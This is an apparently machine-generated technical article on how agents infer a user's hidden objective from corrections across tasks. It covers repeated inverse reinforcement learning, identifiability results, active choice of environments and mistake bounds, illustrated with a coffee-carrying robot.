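# Learning the intended objective from human corrections across many tasks

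## The problem of generalizing from corrections

Learning from corrections is a branch of machine learning that studies agents whose users step in when they do the wrong thing. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car or a language model that does office work. Its user gives it a series of tasks, and nobody can write down in advance everything the user cares about. The agent therefore has to work out what the user wants from a few corrections, then apply it to tasks where it hasn't yet been corrected.

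Take a household robot that carries a cup of coffee to its owner's desk. The shortest route passes over an open laptop. The owner takes hold of the arm and pushes it aside, and the cup travels the rest of the way beside the laptop and somewhat lower than before. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, used nearly this scene, with a person who intervenes because the cup might spill on the laptop. At least four readings fit the push:

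- The owner wants no liquids near electronics.
- The owner wants nothing above the laptop, wet or dry.
- The owner wants the arm to stay low.
- The owner is worried about this laptop today, and tomorrow the old route will be fine again.

The robot cannot choose among them by looking harder at the push, because each would have led the owner to make it. They come apart only in later tasks. This is what the robot should do on the following day under each reading:

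| Task on the following day | No liquids near electronics | Nothing above the laptop | Stay low | Only this laptop, only today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee past the same laptop | Go around | Go around | Go straight, low | Go straight, at the old height |
| A book past the same laptop | Go straight | Go around | Go straight, low | Go straight, at the old height |
| Water past a tablet | Go around | Go straight | Go straight, low | Go straight, at the old height |
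| Coffee across a bare table | Go straight | Go straight | Go straight, low | Go straight, at the old height |

Carrying coffee past the same laptop distinguishes all the readings except the first two from one another, and the task with the book then distinguishes those two. A week of errands across a bare table would show only whether the owner wants the arm low. Four is also a small number of readings for a correction. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and that every further object on the table adds possible explanations.

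### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning, the theory of choosing actions over time, describes a task in a few terms. A *state* is a snapshot of the situation, here the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop. An *action* is something the agent can do next, such as a small movement of the arm, and it leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, higher for states that the person likes better. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward: add up the rewards along the way, count later ones a little less, and average over chance. For a policy $\pi$ that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, with reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, that total is

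$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2) + \dots\right].$$

Much of the work on corrections assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ measurable attributes:

$$r(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(s).$$

Each $\phi_i$ measures one attribute, and each weight $w_i$ expresses how much the person cares about it. For a robot arm that carries coffee over a table, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists the arm's height above the table, the tilt of the cup, and the arm's distance to a laptop, a person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, so $d$ is 8. The agent knows the attributes and has to find the weights. With these eight attributes, a robot can represent "keep away from the laptop" but not "keep liquids away from the laptop", because the distance to the laptop is the same whether the gripper holds coffee or a book.

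Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would make observed behaviour good, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward. IRL assumes that the observed behaviour is good, but many rewards always fit it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because under it no behaviour is better than any other.

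Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's own route across the desk takes 10 seconds, 2 of them above the laptop, at a height of 4 decimetres. The corrected route takes 12 seconds, none of them above the laptop, at a height of 2 decimetres. Let every second subtract 1 point from a route's score, every second above the laptop a further $p$ points, and every decimetre of height $q$ points. The robot's route then scores $-10 - 2p - 4q$ and the corrected one $-12 - 2q$. If the owner prefers the corrected route, the robot can infer only that $p + q > 1$. This is true both of an owner who wants nothing above the laptop ($p = 2$, $q = 0$) and of one who wants the arm low ($p = 0$, $q = 2$). Now suppose the desk is clear and the robot must choose between the same two heights at the same two durations. The low route scores higher only if $q > 1$, so the first owner prefers the high route and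 the second prefers the low one, and the robot has no grounds for choosing between them.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the person never makes a mistake, demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, like corrections, all reduce to inequalities of this type on the weights.

### The correction protocol

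Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated this difficulty as a problem about a sequence of tasks. They were motivated by a concern in AI safety called reward misspecification, in which the reward a designer writes down omits things that people care about. For example, a car rewarded for parallel parking may park neatly but box in the cars next to it. They therefore split the reward into a task reward $R$, which is specific to one task and known to the agent, and an intended objective $\theta_\star$, which is the same in every task and hidden from the agent. The person judges the agent by the sum, $\theta_\star + R$. For the coffee robot, $R$ rewards delivering the cup, while $\theta_\star$ contains the owner's preferences about laptops, liquids and heights.

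Their protocol, which they call repeated IRL, runs as follows.

1. A task arrives with its own setting and its own task reward. The agent has no say in which task it is.
2. The agent chooses a policy using its current estimate of $\theta_\star$.
3. The person compares that policy with the best possible one, judged by $\theta_\star + R$. If the shortfall is smaller than a set tolerance $\varepsilon$, the person accepts and supplies nothing.
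4. Otherwise the task counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour for it.
5. The agent revises its estimate, and the next task arrives.

The person never has to assign a number, since step 3 needs only a yes or a no. Amin and colleagues argue that a fault the person overlooks should not count as a mistake. They score the agent by the number of mistakes it makes over the whole sequence, and they prove an upper limit on that number.

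The protocol assumes that the person can demonstrate a complete policy. If the person demonstrates only a single run, the starting state matters. Amin and colleagues have the person start from the state in which the agent went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state. For example, if the coffee robot's owner carried the cup herself from the beginning, she might walk around the desk and never come near the laptop.

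Robots in practice also tend to learn before the task is over. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a person pushes the robot's arm mid-task, and the robot immediately replans the rest of the movement. The robot learns a reward, not just a new path, so that after a person corrects it to move closer to one table, it will move closer to a second table too.

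### Repeating, generalizing and knowing

After a correction, an agent may repeat the corrected behaviour in the same task, act well in new tasks, or learn the objective itself. People easily mistake one of these for another.

Repeating a correction requires the least of the robot. It stores the path along which the owner pushed its arm and replays it whenever she orders coffee. This works as long as the desk, the laptop and the cup stay where they were. Amin and colleagues observe that if a task never changes, copying one demonstration is enough. But if the owner moves the laptop to the other end of the desk, under the stored path, the robot carries the coffee over it again. The robot can repeat the correction perfectly and still fail in a new task. It also hasn't learned the objective, since it stored only a path and no estimate of what she cares about.

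Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in *OopsieRecover*. They collected five to eight corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks and used them to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Success improved by 40% when the robot started from the same state as in the corrected run, but the fine-tuned model failed to generalize when the researchers moved the objects or changed the kitchen. Their own method used the same interventions plus the person's verbal description of each fault to derive penalties that apply only under stated conditions, such as a penalty for moving the mug too close to the coffee machine during placement. These penalties did work in new positions and new kitchens. The corrections evidently contained more useful information than the model learned by imitating them, at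 least when combined with verbal descriptions.

Corrections to language-model agents' work also help with related tasks on some benchmarks but not others. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, took tasks that an agent had failed, had the agent repair its work until it passed, and gave the full record to an agent working on a related task. On ThinkingBox, a benchmark of insurance and consulting work, agents completed 67 of 100 follow-up tasks with the repaired record, 23 with the record of the failed attempt and 42 with no record. On APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting, the corresponding figures were 45, 45 and 47 when the agents inherited text but no files, so the repaired record didn't help on average.

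An agent can act well in new tasks without knowing the objective. Suppose the owner only ever orders coffee, and the laptop is the only electronic device in the house. A robot that cannot tell whether the rule is "no liquids near electronics" or "nothing above the laptop" will still serve her faultlessly for years, because both rules require the same behaviour for every order. The mistake limit of Amin and colleagues likewise holds even if the agent never identifies $\theta_\star$. Knowing the objective is more useful, since the agent can then compute good behaviour for any task it understands, and the person can stop supervising. But it also takes more varied evidence, since coffee orders alone cannot show what the owner thinks about books.

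### Forms of correction

How much a robot can learn depends on the kind of feedback the person gives. In a **full demonstration**, the owner guides the arm all the way to the desk. If she does it as well as she can, her route is better than every alternative, not just the one the robot had chosen. In a small test problem, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrowed down the weights more than five comparisons, corrections or stops did. Demonstrations can still be ambiguous. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives another example with a cup and a laptop. If the person sometimes guides the arm close to the laptop and sometimes far from it, the robot cannot tell whether she is indifferent to the distance or was busy keeping the cup upright.

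More often the person supplies only a better alternative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, worked with 876 corrections from 120 people and treated each corrected path as preferable to the path it replaced, not as the best one available. The person may have corrected the robot in a hurry to prevent a failure, and the corrected path has to start from wherever the robot had got to. Corrections can also fail to reveal part of the objective. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a robot that has to get past a rug to a goal. The robot can infer from a full demonstration that the person values reaching the goal, because other routes would have missed it, but it cannot infer this from a correction, because every corrected path the person could have chosen ends at the goal.

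A **physical push** is quick, but it changes more than the person intends. Losey and colleagues call the result unintended learning. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes two arms carrying a grocery bag. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which also moves it towards the other arm. A robot that interprets this push in isolation infers that the person wants to squeeze the bag. Some wishes cannot be conveyed by a push at all. Ngui and colleagues point out that if the owner wants the robot to leave cups and laptops apart on the table, moving the arm does not change the distance between them. The robot may also lack the attribute that the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who pushes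 the arm down to keep cups close to the table, when the robot has no attribute for distance to the table. None of the robot's hypotheses explains the push well, so if it has to pick one anyway, it will learn something false.

A **text edit**, such as a changed sentence or a new figure in a spreadsheet, gives the agent the exact result the user wanted, but not the reason for the change or its scope, meaning the future tasks to which it should apply. Zhang and Lin write that when a user accepts a result, this validates the result for the original task but not the scope of its reuse. In one of their cases, the accepted version of a company valuation discounted its final value over full years. The next request explicitly asked for mid-year discounting. The agent calculated both versions and submitted the full-year one, which its notes listed as user-approved.

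A spoken remark can name the relevant attribute, but people often leave it unstated. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gives the example "Stay away", which could refer to the laptop, the table or the person sitting there. The method uses a language model to compare the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration swerves around only the laptop, the remark is probably about the laptop. Combining words and movement in this way required up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language. The combination also helps the coffee robot, but only partly. An owner who pushes the arm aside and says "not over the laptop" has ruled out "stay low", but she has not told the robot whether it may carry a book there or whether she will still mind tomorrow.

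## What corrections can reveal about the objective

Even someone who corrects an agent flawlessly cannot show it her whole objective in one task. Suppose a household robot waits between errands in either the hallway or the kitchen. At each step it can stay put or switch rooms, and it collects the reward of the room it is in. The owner finds it in the hallway and sends it to the kitchen to stay. If $\theta_\star$ is her hidden objective, the robot can conclude only that $\theta_\star(\text{kitchen}) \geq \theta_\star(\text{hallway})$. She may prefer the kitchen by a hundredth of a point or by a whole point, or she may be indifferent and have happened to choose the kitchen. Repeating the same correction would not help the robot tell these cases apart.

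A different task can narrow down how strongly the owner prefers the kitchen. If the hallway has a charger, the task reward $R$ might give the robot 0.5 points for every step it spends there. An owner who prefers the kitchen by 0.1 would then want the robot in the hallway, while one who prefers it by 1 would still want it in the kitchen. One more demonstration shows the robot whether her preference is above or below 0.5.

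Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a larger example, in which a person in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, but some of the shortest paths run through another square, y, which may carry a smaller reward that the person collects on the way. Moving the walls helps an observer tell which explanation is right. In one new maze, the person's behaviour shows that y is rewarding too. In another, she goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives the observer a rough idea of how the two rewards compare. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because more experiments can remove it. They distinguish it from representational ambiguity, which comes from writing the same objective in different ways and which no experiment can remove.

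### Rewards that no task can tell apart

Amin and colleagues made the second kind precise by calling two rewards $\theta$ and $\theta'$ *behaviourally equivalent* if, in every task, the same policies are optimal under $\theta + R$ as under $\theta' + R$. "Every task" means every possible task reward $R$ and every possible environment, where an environment consists of the starting state, the available actions and the states to which they lead. An agent that has found any reward equivalent to $\theta_\star$ can behave optimally from then on, so it does not need to identify $\theta_\star$ itself. Little ambiguity remains, because two rewards are behaviourally equivalent exactly when they differ by the same constant $c$ in every state (Proposition 1).

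The proof uses the share of its time that a policy $\pi$ spends in each state $s$, written $\eta_\pi(s)$, with later steps counting for less, as they do in the total reward. The shares add up to 1. Apart from a fixed factor, the total reward of a policy is the average reward of the states it visits, weighted by these shares:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_s \eta_\pi(s)\,\bigl(\theta(s) + R(s)\bigr).$$

Suppose first that $\theta(s) = \theta'(s) + c$ in every state. The shares add up to 1, so replacing $\theta'$ with $\theta$ adds $c$ to the value of every policy. This does not change which policies are best in any task.

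Now suppose that $\theta - \theta'$ is not constant. Then the difference is smaller in some state $i$ than in some state $j$. Choose the task reward $R = -\theta'$. Under $\theta' + R$, every state has reward 0, so every policy is optimal. Under $\theta + R$, each state $s$ has reward $\theta(s) - \theta'(s)$, so $j$ has a higher reward than $i$. Let the agent choose in $i$ between staying there and moving to $j$, which it can never leave. Staying in $i$ is optimal under $\theta' + R$ but suboptimal under $\theta + R$. Since $\theta$ and $\theta'$ do not give the same optimal policies in this task, they are not equivalent, which completes the proof.

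In the example of the robot in the hallway, suppose one owner values the kitchen at 1, another values it at 0.1, and both value the hallway at 0. The proof sets the task reward in the kitchen to −0.1. The second owner then doesn't mind where the robot waits, while the first still gains 0.9 points per step when it is in the kitchen.

Since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour, Amin and colleagues pick a reference state and set its reward to 0. Every other number in $\theta_\star$ then has a definite value that behaviour can reveal. Amin and Singh's earlier paper left a little more ambiguity because its tasks had no task reward. Without one, multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves behaviour unchanged, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same person. No number of experiments could rule out that she is indifferent to everything,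 either. A task reward of known size solves both problems because it gives the agent a unit of measurement. If the owner gives up 0.5 points of charging to have the robot in the kitchen, the kitchen is worth at least 0.5 to her.

### When the agent can choose any task

Amin and colleagues first work out how many demonstrations an agent needs to find $\theta_\star$ when it can design its own tasks and sees the person's best policy in each one, whether or not the agent has made a mistake. Their algorithm uses the same environment in every task and changes only the task reward, which is always 0 in the reference state. In every other state, the agent can either stay for ever or move to the reference state and remain there.

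Leaving is worth 0 and staying in $s$ is worth $\theta_\star(s) + R(s)$ per step. If the person stays, then $\theta_\star(s) \geq -R(s)$, and if she leaves, then $\theta_\star(s) \leq -R(s)$. By choosing $R(s)$, the agent can therefore compare $\theta_\star(s)$ with any number. The quickest way to find $\theta_\star(s)$ is binary search, which always tests the middle of the remaining interval.

Suppose the hallway is the reference state and the kitchen is worth 0.37 to the owner. The robot initially knows only that this value is between −1 and 1.

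| Task | Task reward in the kitchen | What the owner demonstrates | The value lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stay | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | Leave | 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | Stay | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | Leave | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | Stay | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 6 | −0.34375 | Stay | 0.34375 and 0.375 |
| 7 | −0.359375 | Stay | 0.359375 and 0.375 |

After seven tasks the interval is 1/64 wide, so its midpoint, about 0.367, is within 1/128 of the true value. Each further task halves the maximum error. The agent therefore needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ tasks to get within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, or $O(\log 1/\varepsilon)$ ignoring constant factors.

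The number of tasks needed does not depend on the number of states. In a house with a thousand rooms, the robot keeps an interval for each room and gives each room its own task reward, set to test the middle of that interval. The owner's policy specifies what to do in every room, so one demonstration tests all thousand intervals, and seven tasks are still enough.

This efficiency depends on seeing whole policies. If the owner demonstrated only a single run, she would start in one room and either stay or leave, and the robot would learn her choice for one room instead of a thousand. The efficiency also depends on the agent being free to choose the tasks. If someone else chooses them, they can test one state at a time, and Amin and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of mistakes then grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

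An agent that cannot choose its tasks may still learn the objective. Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could lead the agent into another mistake, its estimate of every component of $\theta_\star$ is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. But the agent cannot reach that point by itself if its tasks vary too little, for example if its owner only ever asks for coffee.

Amin and Singh show that changing the environment can serve the same purpose as the task reward. Their procedure first finds the states that the person likes best and least. It pairs up the candidates, lets her stay in one state or switch to the other, and keeps the winner of each pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. Then, in each remaining state, it offers her a choice between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability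 $1 - \alpha$. Binary search finds the $\alpha$ at which her choice changes, and this gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best. With $n$ states, the procedure takes $O(\log(n/\varepsilon))$ environments, so the number needed does depend on the number of states, but only logarithmically.

### Choosing from a fixed menu of environments

Amin and Singh acknowledge that it is unrealistic to let the agent shape the environment at will. For example, nobody can rebuild a house so that every room has a one-way door to the hallway. They therefore also study an agent that must choose from a fixed menu of environments. This agent keeps track of all the rewards that fit what it has seen so far. Each observed policy adds inequalities that the true reward must satisfy, and each inequality removes part of the set of candidates. The agent tries to make the volume of this set as small as possible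 with few experiments.

Their algorithm is greedy. For each available environment, the agent considers every reward that is still possible and every policy the person might show under it, and finds the outcome that would eliminate the least volume. It then picks the environment whose worst outcome eliminates the most. This looks only one step ahead, but its result can be bounded against the best strategy. If the best strategy can guarantee to eliminate a certain volume with $n$ environments, the greedy one comes within a margin $\delta$ of that volume after at most $n \ln(V/\delta)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume. With a margin of 1% of the initial volume, the greedy strategy needs at most about 46 environments where the best one needs 10. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment never eliminates more volume later in the sequence than it would have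 earlier.

Amin and Singh tested the algorithm on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, in which the experimenter could place the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. With a single maze, this error stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes combined with the best setting of the inference method. With 25 mazes, the better of two random selection methods reduced the error to 0.97, and greedy selection reduced it to 0.27. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, while greedy selection did not. An error of 0.97 can make a square with a reward of 1 look almost worthless, so only greedy selection could reliably distinguish the small rewards from no reward. However, the simulated demonstrators were perfectly optimal, and the program could only approximate the greedy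 rule, by sampling ten mazes at each step.

### What a single environment hides

Sometimes the agent cannot change the environment but can vary the task reward. The desk, the laptop and the robot's possible routes stay the same, but the robot can ask the owner how she would want the cup carried if, say, the high route earned a bonus of 1.5 points. Amin and colleagues show that some parts of the objective can then remain hidden no matter how many such questions the agent asks.

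Suppose the desk allows three equally long routes, which spend 0, 1 and 2 seconds above the laptop at heights of 2, 3 and 4 decimetres. As in the earlier example, the owner subtracts $p$ points for every second above the laptop and $q$ for every decimetre of height. A route with $a$ seconds above the laptop has a height of $a + 2$, so its score is

$$-pa - q(a+2) = -(p+q)\,a - 2q.$$

The last term is the same for all three routes, so it cannot affect the choice between them. The robot can measure $p + q$ to any desired precision by varying the bonus, but it cannot find $p$ and $q$ separately because no route goes high without also going over the laptop.

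In general, describe each of the $K$ available policies by a vector $x^{(k)}$ that lists its $d$ attributes. If there is a direction $v \neq 0$ for which

$$v^\top x^{(1)} = v^\top x^{(2)} = \dots = v^\top x^{(K)},$$

then adding any multiple of $v$ to the objective changes the scores of all policies by the same amount, and the agent learns nothing about $\theta_\star$ along $v$. For the three routes, $v = (1, -1)$, because seconds minus decimetres is always −2. Proposition 1 is a case of the same thing. The shares of time in all states add up to 1 under every policy, so $v = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$ is always a hidden direction when the attributes are the states themselves.

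A direction need not be completely hidden to cause trouble. Amin and colleagues measure how well an environment exposes the objective with a score they call *spread*. Put the vectors $x^{(k)}$ side by side in a matrix $X$ and subtract their average from each. The spread is the $d$-th largest singular value of the result, which measures how much the policies vary in the direction in which they vary least. If it is above zero, Theorem 4 guarantees that there is a sequence of $O(d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon))$ task rewards after which the error in every component of the estimate is at most

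$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}(X)}.$$

The task count comes from their ellipsoid algorithm for limiting mistakes. $K$ counts policies, so it can be enormous. But the bound also holds for any subset of the policies, so one can choose a few that differ widely.

The three routes have a spread of 0. Adding a fourth route at 4 decimetres but beside the laptop raises the spread to about 1.22. If the fourth route instead spends 1 second above the laptop at 3.1 decimetres, nearly the same as the middle route, the spread is only about 0.06. Both additions make $p$ and $q$ identifiable, meaning enough data would determine them, but the guaranteed accuracy is 20 times worse with the near-duplicate.

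### What a little randomness adds

So far the person has always chosen the best action, and the agent has learned only inequalities from her. If she takes the coffee around the laptop every time, it knows that she prefers this route but not by how much. Many papers on inverse reinforcement learning make a different assumption, called entropy regularization. The person maximizes her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions, with a weight $\lambda$ on the bonus. She then chooses better actions more often, but not always. For a single choice between actions $a$ and $b$, this gives

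$$r(a) - r(b) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that she chooses $a$. If she goes around the laptop 88 times out of 100 and $\lambda$ is 1, that route is worth about 2 points more to her. The agent now has an equality. It does have to know $\lambda$, since with a weight of 0.5 the same behaviour would indicate a difference of only 1 point.

Over several steps, even exact probabilities leave something open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given policy. For a reward that may depend on both state and action, they are all the rewards of the form

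$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. One free number per state therefore remains.

To see why these numbers don't affect behaviour, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $v$ be 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Compared with $v = 0$ everywhere, this adds 1 to the reward for every step that starts in the kitchen and subtracts 0.9 for every action that leads into it. A robot that enters the kitchen loses 0.9 now and gains 1 a step later, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, so the changes cancel. Now suppose the kitchen door sticks, so that the same action gets the robot through only half the time. The altered reward still subtracts 0.9 for the action, but the expected discounted gain is only 0.45. The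 two rewards now predict different behaviour, and watching what the owner does with the sticking door can distinguish them.

Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, as can two different discount factors in the same environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test for "sufficiently different". The test uses a matrix of both environments' transition probabilities, suitably discounted, with two columns for every state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of linearly independent columns) is one less than its total number of columns. This condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for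 two grid worlds of 100 squares that differed only in how often a move went astray.

Real environments often fail the test because their states include an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, which evolves independently of what the agent does and of everything else in the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward when such a variable is present. If we add 5 points to every state in which it rains, every policy gains the same amount, because no policy can change how often it rains. The robot therefore cannot learn from the owner's behaviour whether she likes rain, even if it watches her in cities with different climates.

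The agent can often do without this knowledge. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 squares where wind from one of four directions pushed the agent one extra step. As the theorem implies, they could not recover the true reward. But the reward they recovered from four demonstrators, each with a different mix of winds, was good enough to train an optimal policy for any other mix. A reward learned from a set of environments transfers in this way to a new one if watching the person in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

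Knowing which attributes determine the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a company's investments, where productivity fluctuated independently of the company's decisions, the reward could not be identified when its form was unrestricted. Once Rolland and colleagues restricted it to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the algorithm recovered the three weights exactly.

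### How different the environments have to be

All these results assume that the agent knows the person's exact probabilities, but in practice it has to estimate them from a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the rank test can then be badly misleading. In their example, the person prefers the second of two states. Her actions have no effect on where she goes next in the first environment, and a tiny effect in only one state in the second. The two environments together pass the rank test however tiny that effect is. Yet the opposite reward, under which she prefers the first state, fits her behaviour almost perfectly, because she can do little in either environment to get what she wants. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent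 with the reversed reward performs poorly.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment leaves certain changes to the reward undetectable, and these changes form a subspace, the higher-dimensional analogue of a plane. Two such subspaces always share the constant shifts. The angle $\alpha$ between them in the next-closest direction measures how much the second environment adds. If the recovered reward explains the person's behaviour in both environments to within an error $\hat\varepsilon$, then in any environment whatever the agent's shortfall is at most

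$$\frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\alpha/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the problem but not on the angle. At 10 degrees this bound is about 66 times as large as at 90 degrees. With only one environment there is no such general guarantee, but the reward still transfers to environments that are close enough to the original.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, make the same distinction in economics, for firms whose profits depend on what their rivals do: "Identified is not the same as measured." A researcher might observe a firm while its rival enters a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. These are formally three different situations, but they provide almost no information. In the simplest case, if the rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much, the researcher needs about a hundred times as much data. When Liu and Lin checked records of US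 airlines entering routes, even the best-measured effect of a rival had a margin of uncertainty several times wider than the range of observed behaviour.

These guarantees may not carry over well to human corrections. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the idealized model, although their results extend to a wider family of random choice rules. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that transfer generally gets harder as the person's behaviour becomes more predictable. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for someone who always chooses the best action, unless the agent can narrow down the possible rewards in advance. Their experiments used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per environment. If an owner has pushed the robot's arm away from the laptop only five times, the robot has far too little data to estimate the frequencies that the formulas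 require.

### Choosing the most informative environment

When few demonstrations are available, it matters where the agent asks for them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that chooses which environment, from a finite set, to watch the person in next. This suits cases where the scene is easy to rearrange but the person's time is limited, such as a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's position or weight but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known attributes and that the person follows the entropy-regularized model with a known $\lambda$.

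The method starts with a warm-up, in which the agent goes through the environments in turn until its estimate is roughly right. Then it becomes selective. For each environment $P$ it computes a matrix $H_P$ that describes how strongly the person's behaviour there would respond to a small change in each weight. Adding up these matrices for all the demonstrations so far gives a matrix $H$, which describes what the agent already knows. The agent next chooses the environment with the largest value of

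$$g(P) = \left\lVert H^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H^{-1/2} \right\rVert,$$

where the bars denote the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The value is large when behaviour in $P$ depends on weights about which the agent still knows little. The same number also limits how badly the current estimate can fail in $P$, so the agent asks for help where its guarantee is weakest.

Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds the shortfall in the worst of the available environments is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For an agent that keeps cycling through the environments, their bound grows with the number of environments, because the agent may waste most of its demonstrations on environments from which it learns nothing new.

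For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with $n$. It comes from weights that influence behaviour in the new environment but in none of the old ones. If the robot has practised only on bare desks, more demonstrations on bare desks will not show it how the owner feels about laptops, however well those desks are chosen, so someone has to add a desk with a laptop to the set.

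In a test with 100 mazes, an agent that actively chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The paper's figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this comparison. The full method, which includes a warm-up, caught up with the purely active version only after about 60 demonstrations. The proof needs the warm-up, but in these experiments it mostly slowed learning.

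The benefit depends on how the available environments differ. Villin and colleagues also generated sets of ten random environments, collected 100 demonstrations from each set and then tested the agents in 1,000 unseen environments. In one type of set, all the environments differed to a similar degree, while the other type included some near-duplicates and some very unusual environments. The table gives the worst shortfall in the new environments, in hundredths of a point.

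| How the agent chose where to learn | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Actively after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment only, copying behaviour without inferring a reward | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differ evenly, cycling through them works almost as well as actively choosing among them, and most of the improvement comes from using more than one. When they differ unevenly, an agent that cycles through them does hardly better than one that copies behaviour from a single environment, while active choice cuts the shortfall by about a third. When all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward, how the agent chose made no difference.

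In the maze test, the active agent often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated person then wandered at random because she couldn't reach anything she wanted, so the agent could infer that she valued all the reachable squares equally. These environments were all small, with 49 squares in each maze and 20 states in each random environment, and Villin and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

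## An algorithm that limits the number of corrections

An agent that works for someone rarely gets to choose its tasks. Its owner orders coffee when she wants coffee, even if the robot learns nothing from the task. Amin and colleagues therefore let the tasks arrive in any order, even one picked by an adversary who knows what the agent has learned so far and tries to make it fail. The adversary is only a device for the analysis, since a guarantee that holds against it also holds for every real sequence of tasks, even if next month's tasks look nothing like this month's.

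The adversary can keep the robot from identifying the objective by sending the same coffee order every day, but the robot soon gets that order right every time. To cause another mistake, the adversary has to send a task in which the robot's current estimate of the objective leads to a bad choice, and the owner's correction then rules out some of the objectives the robot still considered possible. If every correction rules out a large enough share of them, the robot makes only a limited number of mistakes, even if it never learns everything the owner wants.

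### Tasks as lists of vectors

A task with several steps can have a huge number of policies, such as $4^{10}$ (about a million) when there are 10 states and 4 actions in each. Amin and colleagues treat each policy as a single option and describe it by a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. If every state has its own reward, each number is the share of time that the policy spends in one state. The vector omits the reference state, so $d$ is one less than the number of states. If the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, each number is the policy's average value for one attribute, with later steps counting for less, divided by $d$. This division keeps the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $x$ at or below 1, as long as each attribute lies between −1 and 1.

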